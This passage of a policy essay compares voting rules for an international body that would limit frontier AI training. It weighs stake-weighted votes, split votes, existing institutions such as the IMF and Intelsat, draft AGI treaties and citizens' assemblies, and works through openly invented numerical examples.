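So far, each delegate has voted the way the people at home would want. Suppose B's delegate does so only three times in four. B's people can then expect to gain 45 million units when their delegate gets it right and lose 15 million when the delegate gets it wrong, so the surplus behind B's vote falls from 60 million to 30 million. By Barberà and Jackson's rule, B should have half as many votes as before, and A would win. By the same rule, a country should have no votes if its dictator's votes have no connection with what the people want.

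This follows from their aim, since extra votes don't help people whose delegate ignores them. But it leaves the people of B with less influence because of a government they may never have chosen. Someone would also have to grade every government's loyalty to its people, and governments with low grades would probably refuse to join.

Weighting by stakes also makes the governments of the most exposed people the most valuable to bribe. A's companies would need to win over only one delegate to move B's 60 million votes. Barberà and Jackson's full rule allows a country's vote for a change to count differently from its vote against one. If A's companies were offering bribes, B's vote to keep the cap would be stronger evidence of its people's interests than a vote to lift it, so B's votes could count in full only when cast to keep the cap. In practice, this would come close to making B's decision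 for it.

Elected governments can misrepresent people too. Kurz and colleagues mention that some social groups often don't vote, and that delegates may not share the views of the typical voter at home. Even a government that follows the majority can vote against its people's interests as a whole. Suppose lifting the cap would benefit 15 million people in country E by one unit each and harm 5 million others, who live in a region with an old power grid, by five units each. The majority wants to lift the cap, although the country would lose 10 million units overall. Any votes E's delegate casts for lifting it push the total in the wrong direction.

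Better weights alone cannot solve this. *Collective Bias Models in Two-Tier Voting Systems and the Democracy Deficit* (2021) compares the vote in a council of delegates with the vote of the whole population, and notes that in general no set of weights keeps the gap between the two small for every way people might split their votes.

### Split votes and seats for other groups

A delegate could instead split the country's votes between the two sides. In the vote on the cap, A would cast 60 million votes for lifting it and 20 million for keeping it, as its people would if they voted directly.

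Governments are unlikely to split their votes voluntarily. *The Winner-Take-All Dilemma* (Kikuchi and Koriyama, 2022) proves that when no group has half the votes, each group does best by casting all its votes for the side its majority prefers, whatever the others do. Yet some way of splitting votes would always leave every group better off if they all adopted it. Each group therefore faces a prisoner's dilemma, so the rule has to bind everyone at once, for example through the founding treaty.

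The treaty would have to set the weights and the splitting rule together. Kikuchi and Koriyama illustrate this with Florida and New York, which have 29 votes each, and Wyoming, which has three. When each state casts its votes as a block, any two states win, and people in each state get their way 62.5 per cent of the time. If all three states split their votes in proportion to opinion, the figure rises to about 67 per cent in Florida and New York but falls to about 52 per cent in Wyoming. If the states also had equal weights, people in each would get their way about 64 per cent of the time. That is better for everyone than block voting, though Florida and New York would prefer to keep their larger weights.

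Country E's votes would have to be split by how much each side has at stake, not just by how many people are on it. Its people have 40 million units at stake, so a split by headcount would put 30 million votes on lifting the cap and 10 million on keeping it, while a split by stakes would put 15 million on lifting it and 25 million on keeping it. The body would need estimates for groups within each country, which are harder to make than national averages, and it could not trust a dictatorship to report them honestly. A government that lost the argument at home would also find it harder to bargain abroad, because it could not promise anyone all of its country's votes.

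Split votes can also make a high threshold harder to meet. If opinion in every country divides 60 to 40 in favour of lifting a cap, only 60 per cent of the votes go to lifting it. Under a two-thirds rule the cap would stay, even though a majority in every country wanted it lifted. With block votes, the decision to lift it would be unanimous. A body that introduces split votes should reconsider its thresholds at the same time.

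Another remedy is to give seats to groups other than states. An elected council from E's exposed region could cast 25 million votes for keeping the cap, and the national government could cast the other 15 million for lifting it. This protects the minority without relying on the government to report its interests. The body must subtract the region's votes from the national total to avoid counting the same people twice.

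Seats are harder to arrange for people who cannot choose a representative freely. A humanitarian organisation might vote for people under a dictatorship, but those people could not authorise or dismiss it, and companies could try to influence it through donations. Once separate seats exist, other groups will ask for them too, and a nurse in the exposed region might belong to three of those groups. Governments may refuse to join a body that seats their opponents, and some would punish people for taking part. Where that danger is serious, a seat with the right to speak and propose options, but without a vote, may be safer, though it leaves the government's block of votes intact.

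## Institutions that could give some people more say

States have accepted unequal votes for about a century, though rarely because some people had more at stake. *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of very advanced AI, includes a count of 266 organisations from the decades after the Second World War. About 45 per cent decided by majority with equal votes, 35 per cent required unanimity and 20 per cent weighted their members' votes. Forethought calls the overview rough and took much of it from conversations with language models, so anyone designing an institution should check the treaties before copying a rule.

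Weighted votes were easiest to introduce where an organisation had a narrow job and an obvious way to measure each member's interest in it. After the First World War, organisations that managed trade in a single commodity began to weight votes by members' imports and exports. A body that sets AI limits would also have a narrow job, but no figure as simple as a country's exports measures what people have at stake in those limits.

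### What existing bodies count as a stake

| Body | What brings a state influence | What this mostly reflects |
|---|---|---|
| International Monetary Fund (IMF) | The size of its economy, its cross-border payments, swings in its foreign income, and its reserves | Contribution |
| Intelsat | Use of the satellites, with investment to match | Contribution and benefit |
| Board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Advanced nuclear technology, or election by other members | Capability |
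| Council of the International Seabed Authority | Buying or exporting the minerals, investing in mining, or being a developing country | Contribution, benefit and exposure to loss |
| Montreal Protocol | At first, use of the harmful chemicals; since 1990, membership of a developed or developing group | Capacity to cause harm, then group membership |
| Global Environment Facility | Money given, with a separate count of states | Contribution |

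The IMF lends to governments in financial trouble. Each member's quota determines how much it pays in and most of its votes, and a formula guides the quotas. The formula gives a weight of 50 per cent to the size of a country's economy, 30 per cent to its cross-border payments, 15 per cent to how much its trade income and capital flows vary, and 5 per cent to its reserves.

Variability is the only one of these that resembles exposure to harm, since a country with unstable foreign income is more likely to need a loan. But the formula measures it in money. Suppose country A has a $2 trillion economy and its foreign income typically swings by 5 per cent of that, or $100 billion, while country B has a $10 billion economy and swings of 40 per cent, or $4 billion. A gets 25 times as much credit for variability, although the swings do far more damage in B.

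The IMF also divides about 5 per cent of its votes equally among members. If A and B were the only members, and every part of the formula were proportional to the size of their economies, B would have about 3 per cent of the votes, most of them from this equal share. Changing the quotas requires 85 per cent of all votes, and the United States has enough votes to block a change alone.

Intelsat, which ran a worldwide system of communications satellites from 1964, tied votes to each member's use, measured first by its long-distance telephone traffic and later by its traffic on the satellites. Use comes closer to measuring a stake because it shows who benefited, but it ignores harm, which hardly mattered for telephone satellites and would matter a great deal for AI. Suppose a quarter of A's people and 0.7 per cent of B's use frontier models, roughly the rates the World Bank found for ChatGPT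 among internet users in rich and poor countries. A would then have 10 million users and B would have 70,000, so B would get less than 1 per cent of the votes.

The IAEA's board has 35 members, each with one vote. Thirteen seats go to states with advanced nuclear technology, and the general conference of all members elects the other 22. Advanced technology therefore gets a state a seat but no extra votes. The 22 elected members can outvote the 13 on most decisions, but the budget and the choice of director general need a two-thirds majority, so the 13 can block those if they vote together. A state gets no extra say for being downwind of another state's reactor.

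The Seabed Authority, which licenses deep-sea mining, comes closest to taking potential losses into account. Its council reserves four seats each for the largest consumers of the minerals, the largest investors in seabed mining, and exporters of the minerals. Exporters have seats largely because seabed mining could take away their income. Most of the other 24 seats go to developing countries, including some that are landlocked or have large populations. An important decision needs two-thirds of the whole council, and a majority in any of these groups can block it. Three exporters, whether they would lose a whole industry or a small part of one, can therefore block a decision that the other 33 members support.

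The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, originally let its parties tighten the limits by a two-thirds vote if those in favour accounted for at least half of the chemicals' consumption. A 1990 amendment replaced the consumption test with a requirement for majorities among both the developing countries and the other parties. Neither version gave extra votes to populations at high risk of skin cancer. For AI, the nearest equivalent to the consumption test would be a test based on computing power, which would give the most influence to the states that create the danger.

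The Global Environment Facility, which funds environmental projects in poorer countries, also uses a *double majority* when its council votes formally. A proposal needs the support of 60 per cent of the participating states, and its supporters must together provide 60 per cent of the money, so donors and recipients can each block what the other wants.

A double majority avoids the need to estimate stakes, but the result depends on which rule is already in force. Suppose adopting, changing or lifting an AI cap requires a majority of developer states and a majority of the rest. B and countries like it can then keep an existing cap, but A and other developer states can block a cap if there isn't one yet. B's people have six units at stake either way, but they get what they need only if a cap already exists.

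### Votes by equity

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) outlines an "Intelsat for AGI", in which several governments would together build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Members would promise not to use more than 10^27 operations to train a model without the project's approval. Whoever controlled the project's votes would therefore control this limit on frontier AI.

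The nine founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making advanced chips. Votes would follow equity, divided as follows:

- 52 per cent for the United States
- 15 per cent for the other eight founders together
- 23 per cent for sale in stages to other countries, companies and individuals, although only countries could vote
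- 10 per cent for countries in good standing, half of it in equal shares and half by population

To be in good standing, a country must not have attacked a member or trained models above the threshold without permission. A country in good standing would also get access to some of the project's models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty.

It is unclear whether the reserved 10 per cent carries votes. The draft ties votes to equity and expressly denies them only to companies and individuals, which suggests that countries in good standing could vote. But the draft treaty lists influence over decisions among the benefits that members receive beyond those given to non-members in good standing, which suggests that they could not. Either way, they would have no seat on the board, which requires more than 1 per cent of the investment. If the reserved shares did carry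 votes, a country of B's size would have about 0.03 per cent of the total.

The answer matters more for the United States. The table treats each per cent of equity as one vote and excludes non-voting shares from the total.

| Shares that carry votes | US share of the votes | Further votes the US needs for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 52% | 14.7 |
| All except the reserved 10 | 58% | 8 |
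| Only the founders' 67, because companies have bought the 23 for sale and the reserved 10 carry no votes | 78% | None |
| The founders' 67 and the reserved 10, before any sales | 68% | None |

Most decisions need only a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone, however the other members voted. Major decisions need two-thirds. If all the shares carry votes, the United States and the other eight founders together have just enough to reach two-thirds, and nothing can pass without the United States.

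In the main proposal, a major decision also needs the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so four of the other eight could block the United States. The draft treaty in the appendix omits this condition, which would let the United States make even major decisions alone in the last two cases in the table.

Major decisions include when to deploy a model, when to release its weights (the numbers that let anyone run it), whether a country is in good standing, and whether to amend the treaty. They don't include approving a training run or changing the 10^27 threshold, which the draft leaves to the project. So the United States could probably loosen this limit alone.

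Forethought also proposes some protection that doesn't depend on votes. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches to shut down the data centres. If technically possible, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted weights, and two-thirds of the founders would have to agree to unlock a model. A founder with 2 per cent of the votes might therefore have real power, but B would have no switch.

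The case for giving the United States 52 per cent is that it already leads in AI and would probably dominate without a project, so it would refuse anything less. Forethought limits the number of founders because small groups agree faster, and accepts that the choice is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population".

The shares are also far from proportional to stakes. About 4 per cent of the world's people live in the United States. For 52 per cent of the votes to match their stakes, the average American would need about 25 times as much at stake as the average person elsewhere. That might be true of some decisions about how to share profits, but hardly of a catastrophe that could reach everyone. Equity also depends on what a country pays in, while B's people would have the same six units at stake in the cap whether or not their government could afford a share.

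### A council of two

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty intended to stop such a project. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 operations and require approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction on the present course.

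An executive council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement. It could act only if both agreed, and either could veto decisions by the technical body that runs the controls. The council could invite other states to its debates and could share sensitive information with them, but they would have no vote. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve each monitored training run in writing, so a university in Kenya or California that wanted to train a medium-sized model would need signatures from American and Chinese inspectors.

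Scher and colleagues argue that no agreement can work without the United States and China. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody held other countries to the limit, the next developer might take a couple of years to catch up. A small council could also change the rules quickly. Scher and colleagues leave open which states might join it later and expect this to depend on bargaining strength.

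Under this draft, only two governments vote on the limits, and their countries have roughly a fifth of the world's people. The draft is furthest from proportionality on extinction, the main danger it addresses. Everyone alive has about the same to lose from extinction, so weighting votes by stakes would give about four-fifths of them to people outside the two countries.

The draft might still protect B's people better than Forethought's project would. A low cap would be in force from the start, and neither superpower could raise it alone. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could tighten the thresholds for 30 days without waiting for the council. But the cap would be secure only as long as the United States and China disagreed about loosening it. If they agreed that a larger model was worth the risk to other people's power grids, B could do nothing to stop them.

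### Reserved seats and vetoes

A body can also reserve seats for exposed people, which gives them more say without weighting anyone's vote. Gavi, which helps poorer countries get vaccines, does this. According to Forethought's overview, its board has five seats for developing countries, the same number as for donors, and one each for civil society, the vaccine industry and research institutes.

An AI body that copied this could give five seats to developer states and five to populations bearing only risk. If the two groups disagreed, either could get a majority by winning over two of the other three members. Those three seats would therefore be extremely valuable, and an AI company would probably hold one of them. Each group would also keep the same number of seats whether a decision threatened B's grid or only its hospital software.

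A veto gives an exposed group more protection than a few seats. But Levy and O'Flynn write in *Vetoes, deadlock and deliberative umpiring* that vetoes for ethnic or national groups, as in Northern Ireland and Bosnia, have often led to severe deadlock and can raise the risk of renewed violence. They consider letting umpires oversee how groups use such vetoes.

An AI body could have an umpire check each veto against what people have at stake. Lifting the cap would bring A's people 40 million units in total, so the umpire could uphold a veto by B's 10 million people only if each of them stood to lose more than four units. This gives the same result as a weighted vote, but nobody has to estimate stakes until someone uses a veto. The disadvantage is that the umpire would decide every close case.

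Umpires would also need a rule for whether the cap stays in place while they deliberate. If it does, B can gain months by making a weak claim. If A may go ahead in the meantime, the company could finish training the model or release it before the ruling.

### Citizens' assemblies and voters who weigh other people's stakes

All these arrangements leave the decision to governments. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), an essay by the political theorist Hélène Landemore with Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang, instead proposes a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of governments and AI companies. Landemore has long argued for assemblies of randomly chosen citizens who hear evidence and discuss it before deciding.

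With an equal lottery, each person has the same chance of a seat. In an assembly of 1,000 people from A and B, about 800 would come from A. The organisers could instead draw seats in proportion to stakes, with 400 from A and 600 from B. This would apply the proportionality principle to the lottery, and every member would still have one vote. It would also bring back the problem of who estimates the stakes.

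The makeup of an assembly may matter less than that of a council, because assembly members are supposed to listen and can change their minds. Two hundred people from B could explain to the other 800 what a month without electricity is like. But if members kept voting with their compatriots, an equal lottery would still give A a four-to-one majority.

In an earlier Noema essay, Landemore treats a global online consultation as the first step towards such an assembly. AI models would run it and could produce a draft within months. People would then discuss the draft with one another online. Finally, local and national assemblies would feed into a global one that could ratify, change or replace the text. Landemore doesn't expect the result to be legally binding. It would work like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments can ignore with some damage to their reputations. States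 that refused to take part might also lose access to joint safety research and chip supplies.

*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* recommends assemblies for judging what a society values and how much risk it will accept, since this benefits from slow discussion and doesn't require members to diagnose an urgent technical failure. An assembly chosen by equal lottery could therefore be a good way to set the maximum acceptable risk of extinction, where everyone has about the same stake, but it would be a poor way to decide whether a company must shut down a model immediately.

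The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and democratic publics* argues that researchers focus too much on random selection and deliberation, and recommends studying lasting democratic publics instead. This is a serious concern for AI limits, because people will have to revisit them as models improve. An assembly that disbands after a few months cannot check the next year whether companies followed its decision. Unions, charities and news organisations can keep pressing companies for longer, at least within their own countries.

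Tanasoca (2025), in *Proportionality in its place*, would have voters do the weighting themselves. Before casting one equal vote, each citizen would weigh everyone's claims, including her own, by how much the decision affects each person. Each citizen would therefore both make a claim and judge other people's claims.

In the vote between A and B, this could produce the right result with equal votes. If all 10 million people in B vote to keep the cap, it stays as long as just over 15 million of A's 40 million people decide that B's losses outweigh their own gains. Officials don't assign weights, so nobody has to tell the nurse in A that her possible loss counts for little. If citizens judge independently, their errors may also do less damage than a single office's mistake would.

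But this method depends most on the people who have the least reason to make the effort. Someone in A has to learn about power grids in a country she may never visit, and then perhaps vote against her own interests. If A's voters don't bother, B loses by four to one, and no one can tell from the count that they ignored B. Weighted votes protect B even when A's voters are selfish, if the weights are fair.

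Tanasoca's idea is also hard to apply to diplomats. A's delegate represents A's people and could lose the job for putting outsiders first. Members of a citizens' assembly have no such obligation, so they are better placed to weigh everyone's stakes. The organisers could help by presenting estimates of what each population has at stake and inviting people from those populations to challenge them.

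### A stronger voice for countries without frontier AI

In *Voice and Access in AI*, Adan, Trager and colleagues (2024) argue that the countries whose people they call the "Global AI Majority" are largely shut out of both developing and governing AI. These countries are mainly in Africa, Latin America, South and Southeast Asia and parts of Eastern Europe. The paper's proposals include better internet access, training in AI and stronger regional bodies, along with safety assurances that would make developer states more willing to share access.

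Regional bodies could help countries get technical expertise, which votes do not provide. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, connect unequal access to decisions with gaps in education and digital infrastructure that keep countries dependent. B's delegate could have 60 million votes and still have nobody at home who can check what A's companies say about a model. Ten countries like B could jointly pay for a team of engineers, even if each could not afford its own.

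A regional body should be careful about voting as one block, however, because its members may disagree about a limit. A single delegate would then hide the minority's stakes, just as a national delegate can. The label "Global AI Majority" similarly covers countries that hope to build frontier AI, others that mostly want cheap access to it and others that mainly face the risks. A single seat reserved for all of them might go to a country like C, whose people want the cap lifted.

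Speaking at international meetings has so far brought such countries little power. The India AI Impact Summit was the first in its series held in a Global Majority country, and it put more emphasis on the needs of those countries. Yet Tech Policy Press' *Multistakeholder promises and power gaps in global AI summits* points out that the New Delhi declaration has no way to track whether anyone keeps the voluntary commitments. Connected by Data's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* proposes a permanent channel between local communities and global meetings on AI. This channel would help organisers learn what is at stake in places like B, but it would not oblige governments to act on that information.

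### Why developer states would agree

A developer state might accept a body that could outvote it if that body would also restrain the state's rivals. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint makes sense for each side only if that side is confident enough that the other is restrained too.

Landemore and Tang describe this situation as a *stag hunt*. In this game, hunters can catch a stag if they all cooperate, but each may leave to catch a hare for fear that the others will do so first. Suppose two developer states each gain ten units if both slow down and four if both race. If only one slows down, it gets nothing and the other gets seven. Each state then does best by matching the other's choice.

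If *p* is the probability that the rival slows down, a state can expect a payoff of 10*p* from slowing down and 7*p* + 4(1 − *p*) from racing. Slowing down is better if *p* is above 4/7, or about 57 per cent. Inspections that raise a state's estimate of *p* from 40 to 70 per cent would therefore change its best choice without any threat of punishment. Landemore and Tang think assurance requires verification and a witness that every side believes. They doubt that evaluators can reassure a rival if the companies hire them and set the standards.

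The outcome depends on how much a state expects to gain by racing alone. If that were worth 12 units instead of seven, racing would be better whatever the rival did, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. No amount of trust would then prevent a race, so the states would need penalties. A government may see the choice this way if it expects the first superintelligence to give it lasting dominance, but it will not if it expects such a system to escape everyone's control.

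Assurance that other states will keep to the same limits can make a body worth joining, even for a state that will lose votes in it. Lifting the cap would bring each person in A one unit. But if A stays outside and lifts its own cap, C may start building frontier AI too, and the added danger from their rivalry might take 1.5 units from each person in A. A would then lose 20 million units overall by staying out. It is better off joining, even if B always outvotes it on the cap, as long as the body can hold C to the same limit.

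This explains why A would make an agreement with C but not why either would give votes to B. Scher and colleagues go roughly that far, proposing votes for two powers and inspections for everyone else. Forethought lists ways other countries could press the United States for a share of control, such as withholding chips or the machines that make them, closing their markets, or forbidding their citizens to work on American AI projects. These methods would work for the Netherlands or South Korea, but B makes no chips, and its market is too small for closing it to put pressure on anyone.

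Countries that might build frontier AI have a different kind of leverage, because a halt fails if they ignore it. Forethought proposes giving them profits and access to models in return for not racing or stealing weights. Bargaining like this tends to reward states that can help or disrupt the project, and it leaves out people the project could harm who have no way to affect it. A designer who wants B to have a vote therefore can't rely on B to bargain for it alone.

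Past negotiations suggest which voting rules powerful states will accept. They tolerated equal votes in the UN General Assembly because its resolutions would not bind them, and in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade partly because they could easily leave. When the Seabed Authority was formed in 1994, the United States wanted weighted votes and did not join, according to Forethought. Intelsat's first agreements, by contrast, guaranteed the United States more than half the votes. The United States could have built the satellites alone, but it gave up some control because it valued the good publicity of an international organisation.

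Even there, the United States protected itself against delay. At first, important decisions needed its votes and at least another 12.5 per cent, which meant winning over some Europeans. If they held out for 60 days, the additional share needed for some of those decisions fell to 8.5 per cent, which the United States could get without them. An AI body could use a similar rule to help exposed countries instead, letting them delay the lifting of a cap for up to a year. Developer states would find that easier to accept than a permanent veto. The delay would help B if a year was long enough to repair its grid.

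Giving exposed countries votes could also make a developer state's promises more believable. Under Forethought's plan, China would have good reason to doubt a limit that the United States could probably loosen alone. If loosening it also required the consent of countries with much to lose, China could be more confident that it would last. The United States would give up some freedom, but it might get Chinese restraint in return. This argument works only for countries whose governments neither superpower can easily buy.

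Unfair shares may also make an agreement less effective. Forethought's overview associates weighted voting with making it easier to recruit powerful states, but also with lower compliance and a greater risk that members exploit weaker ones. A worldwide cap needs countries that might host hidden data centres to comply, which is a practical reason to give them a say. This reason is weaker for B if its grid is so unreliable that nobody would build a data centre there.

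States could begin with unequal shares and change them later. In 1973 Intelsat adopted new agreements that capped the United States at 40 per cent of the votes, however much it used the satellites. Forethought's treaty would likewise be temporary, with a permanent arrangement due within five years of the arrival of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Intelsat's members could correct the shares after nine years because the early decisions had not done lasting harm, but an AI project could do such harm in its first year by releasing a model's weights. Even a temporary treaty should therefore require the consent of the most exposed populations for irreversible decisions.

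## A worked division of votes among states and populations

Countries A and B show how each rule works, but a real scheme would have to divide votes among billions of people with very different prospects. The model below divides votes among five groups on a single question, whether to cap frontier AI. All its numbers are invented, so anyone who disagrees with one can change it and recalculate.

Developer states have 1.75 billion people, about as many as the United States and China together. Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian ambassador who co-chaired the UN's Global Dialogue, says in UN News' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026) that frontier developers are "basically concentrated" in those two countries. Another billion people live in other rich members of the agreement, and 3 billion in its developing members. Excluded states have 1.25 billion people. The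 agreement would normally give them no vote, but the model includes them to show what a vote would be worth. The remaining 1.2 billion people belong to populations that bear only risk.

Without a cap, a person in a developer state can expect to gain 5 units of well-being, compared with 3 in other rich member states, 1 in developing member states and 1.5 in excluded states, which could then try to build frontier AI themselves. People who bear only risk gain nothing. Everyone also faces an added probability *p* of a catastrophe in which they would lose 100 units. If *p* is 2 per cent, each person's expected loss is 2 units.

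| Group | People (billions) | Expected gain | Gain minus loss at *p* = 2% | Votes (billions) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer states | 1.75 | 5 | +3 | 5.25 | 43% |
| Other rich members | 1.0 | 3 | +1 | 1.0 | 8% |
| Developing members | 3.0 | 1 | −1 | 3.0 | 24% |
| Excluded states | 1.25 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.625 | 5% |
| Populations bearing only risk | 1.2 | 0 | −2 | 2.4 | 20% |
| Total | 8.2 | | | 12.275 | 100% |

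A group's votes are its population multiplied by the net stake of each person in it. Developer states have 1.75 billion times 3, or 5.25 billion votes, which is 43 per cent of the total.

### A minority that wins

Developer states and other rich members want no cap, and together they have 6.25 billion votes. The other three groups want a cap and have 6.025 billion. So "no cap" wins with 51 per cent of the votes, although two thirds of the people (5.45 billion of 8.2 billion) would be better off with a cap.

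This happens because each winner has more at stake on average. Without a cap, the 2.75 billion people who oppose one would gain about 2.3 units each on average, while the 5.45 billion who want one would lose about 1.1 units each. There are about twice as many losers as winners, but the average winner gains slightly more than twice what the average loser loses.

Anyone who accepted B's victory over A can't object to this result merely because the winners are a minority, since B had a fifth of the people and won for the same reason.

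The narrow margin is a better reason for concern. Without a cap, the total gain is 16.625 billion units, and each percentage point of risk subtracts 8.2 billion, so the two sides tie when *p* is about 2.03 per cent. At 2.1 per cent the cap wins, and no panel of forecasters could tell 2.1 per cent from 2 per cent. The body should treat such a result as a tie and apply its rule for close votes. The result also depends on counting a unit equally for everyone. If the body gave units 4 per cent more weight for the three losing groups, because most of their people are poorer, the cap would win.

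However good the estimates are, people who bear only risk could also complain that the result is unfair, because they each lose 2 units and get nothing in return. The winners could compensate all the losers and still have 225 million units left, about 0.08 for each winner. If they paid, everyone would be better off without a cap. But winning the vote doesn't oblige them to pay, and compensation is of little use to someone who dies in the catastrophe.

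Angell and Huseby do not think autonomy justifies every result. They hold that people's equal moral worth rules out sacrificing some people's vital interests to benefit others, except in extreme cases. If losing 100 units means death, exposing over a billion people to a 2 per cent chance of death for the sake of other people's incomes comes close to what they rule out. Even if the body counted the votes correctly, it could reasonably have kept that option off the ballot.

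A separate equal vote on the maximum acceptable risk would take extinction out of the weighted vote. If people accept risk up to the point where it cancels out their gain, the most they will accept is 5 per cent in developer states, 3 per cent in other rich members, 1.5 per cent in excluded states and 1 per cent in developing members, while people who bear only risk accept none. Just over half of all people would then want a maximum of 1 per cent or less, so an option that adds 2 per cent would be ruled out before the weighted vote. The weighted vote alone would have accepted anything up to 2.03 per cent. The separate vote therefore favours people with little to gain, even though everyone has the same amount to lose.

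### How the shares change as the risk grows

The next table gives each group's share of the votes at different levels of risk. Some columns don't add up to 100 because of rounding.

| Group | Share of population | Net stakes, *p* = 2% | Net stakes, *p* = 5% | Net stakes, *p* = 50% | Gross stakes, *p* = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer states | 21% | 43% | 0% | 20% | 37% |
| Other rich members | 12% | 8% | 8% | 12% | 15% |
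| Developing members | 37% | 24% | 49% | 37% | 27% |
| Excluded states | 15% | 5% | 18% | 15% | 13% |
| Populations bearing only risk | 15% | 20% | 25% | 15% | 7% |

As the added risk grows, developer states' share of the votes falls to zero and then rises. With no added risk, they would have 53 per cent of the votes, close to the 52 per cent that Forethought's plan gives the United States alone. At 5 per cent added risk, each of their people expects to gain five units and lose five, so these states have no votes. At 10 per cent, each person would lose five units overall without a cap, and developer states have 13 per cent of the votes. At 50 per cent, their share of the votes almost equals their share of the population.

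Vote shares move towards population shares because the danger threatens everyone with the same loss, while gains differ by at most five units. At 2 per cent, someone in a developer state has six times as much at stake as someone in an excluded state. At 50 per cent, everyone has between 45 and 50 units at stake, so each group's votes depend mainly on its population.

In this model, weighting by stakes comes close to equal votes only when the risk is high enough to make the decision easy. Once the risk is above 5 per cent, every group is better off with the cap, so the cap would stay under any division of the votes. The division matters only if some people expect to gain from having no cap or reject the official estimate. If officials put the risk at 50 per cent but people in developer states thought it negligible, those people would vote against the cap and lose, because they would have only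 20 per cent of the votes.

The vote shares also approach population shares only if the catastrophe would harm everyone about equally. If people who bear only risk would each lose 200 units instead of 100, they would have about 26 per cent of the votes at a risk of 50 per cent, although they make up 15 per cent of the population.

Developer states get no votes at 5 per cent partly because the calculation uses averages. If half their people gained ten units without a cap and the other half gained nothing, each person would have five units at stake, and developer states would have 26 per cent of the votes, split evenly between the two sides. Using only the average would leave 1.75 billion people without a vote on a decision that mattered a great deal to all of them.

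With gross stakes and a risk of 2 per cent, someone in a developer state has seven units at stake and someone who bears only risk has two. Developer states' share of the vote falls from 43 to 37 per cent, but the share held by people who bear only risk falls much further, from 20 to 7 per cent, while that of other rich members nearly doubles. "No cap" wins with 52 per cent. It would keep winning until the risk reached about 2.55 per cent, although people as a whole are worse off without a cap once the risk passes 2.03 per cent.

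### Comparison with equal votes

Suppose two of the UN's 193 members are developer states, 45 are other rich members, 80 are developing members, 26 are excluded states and 40 have populations that bear only risk. If each state has one vote, developer states have 1 per cent of the votes, other rich members 23 per cent, developing members 41 per cent, excluded states 13 per cent and the last group 21 per cent.

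The table shows which option wins under each rule.

| Added risk of catastrophe | One vote per person | One vote per state | Net stakes | Gross stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | No cap | No cap | No cap | No cap |
| 1% to 2.03% | Cap | Cap | No cap | No cap |
| 2.03% to 2.55% | Cap | Cap | Cap | No cap |
| Above 2.55% | Cap | Cap | Cap | Cap |

Equal votes produce a cap once the risk passes 1 per cent, because developing members and populations bearing only risk then both want one, and together they make up a majority of people and of states. A risk of 1.5 per cent is a fairer test of the two approaches than 2 per cent, because the weighted result is no longer close. People who want no cap then have 7.6 billion units at stake and those who want one have 3.3 billion, so equal votes would give up a total gain of 4.3 billion units. Someone who still prefers equal votes must think that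 equal standing, or protection for people with nothing to gain, is worth that much.

The rules disagree only when the risk is between 1 and 2.55 per cent. Estimates of catastrophic risk from AI cover a much wider range, so the choice of estimate may often matter more than the choice of voting rule.

One vote per state has strong political support. Foreign ministers of the Group of 77 reaffirmed the equality of states in their *Ministerial Declaration* (2026). The group is a coalition of developing countries that often speaks jointly with China, and the ministers say that the Group of 77 and China represent two thirds of the world's nations and of humanity. A bloc of that size could win any vote decided by a simple majority of states. In *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture*, Bąk, Sarin and Mak (2026) likewise value the UN as the only forum where every member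 country has an equal seat.

This rule works more easily when little depends on the vote. In February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to 2, with 2 abstentions, to approve the members of the UN's scientific panel on AI, according to a policy brief from the South Centre, a research organisation of developing countries. The panel has no power over developers. If developer states had only 1 per cent of the votes in a body that could stop them from training a model, they would have far more reason to stay out of it.

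Equal votes are not always the best rule for developing members either. In this model, one vote per state gives them 41 per cent of the votes whatever the risk. Weighting by net stakes gives them 24 per cent when the risk is 2 per cent and 49 per cent when it is 5 per cent.

A body could also give equal votes only to the people with the most at stake. According to *Optimal enfranchisement* (2026), restricting the vote this way is best when nobody can predict how one person's opinion will differ from another's, and the electorate should be smaller when stakes are more concentrated. But if everyone's opinion is independently more likely to be on one side than the other, adding voters also makes the right decision more likely, as in Condorcet's jury theorem.

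Neither condition holds here, because each group's interests are known in advance. Whoever set the minimum stake needed to vote could therefore choose the result. At a risk of 2 per cent, people in developer states have the most at stake, with three units each, followed by those who bear only risk, with two. If only these two groups can vote, "no cap" wins by 1.75 billion to 1.2 billion. If everyone with at least one unit at stake can vote, the cap wins by 4.2 billion to 2.75 billion.

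### What developing members stand to gain and lose

In July 2026 Uruguay delivered the G77's *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026) at the Global Dialogue in Geneva. The group's developing countries said they hoped AI would bring better public services, schools and health care, more productive farms, stronger protection against climate change and more varied economies. They warned that these benefits would not come automatically, because they depend on infrastructure, skills, finance and freedom to set national policy.

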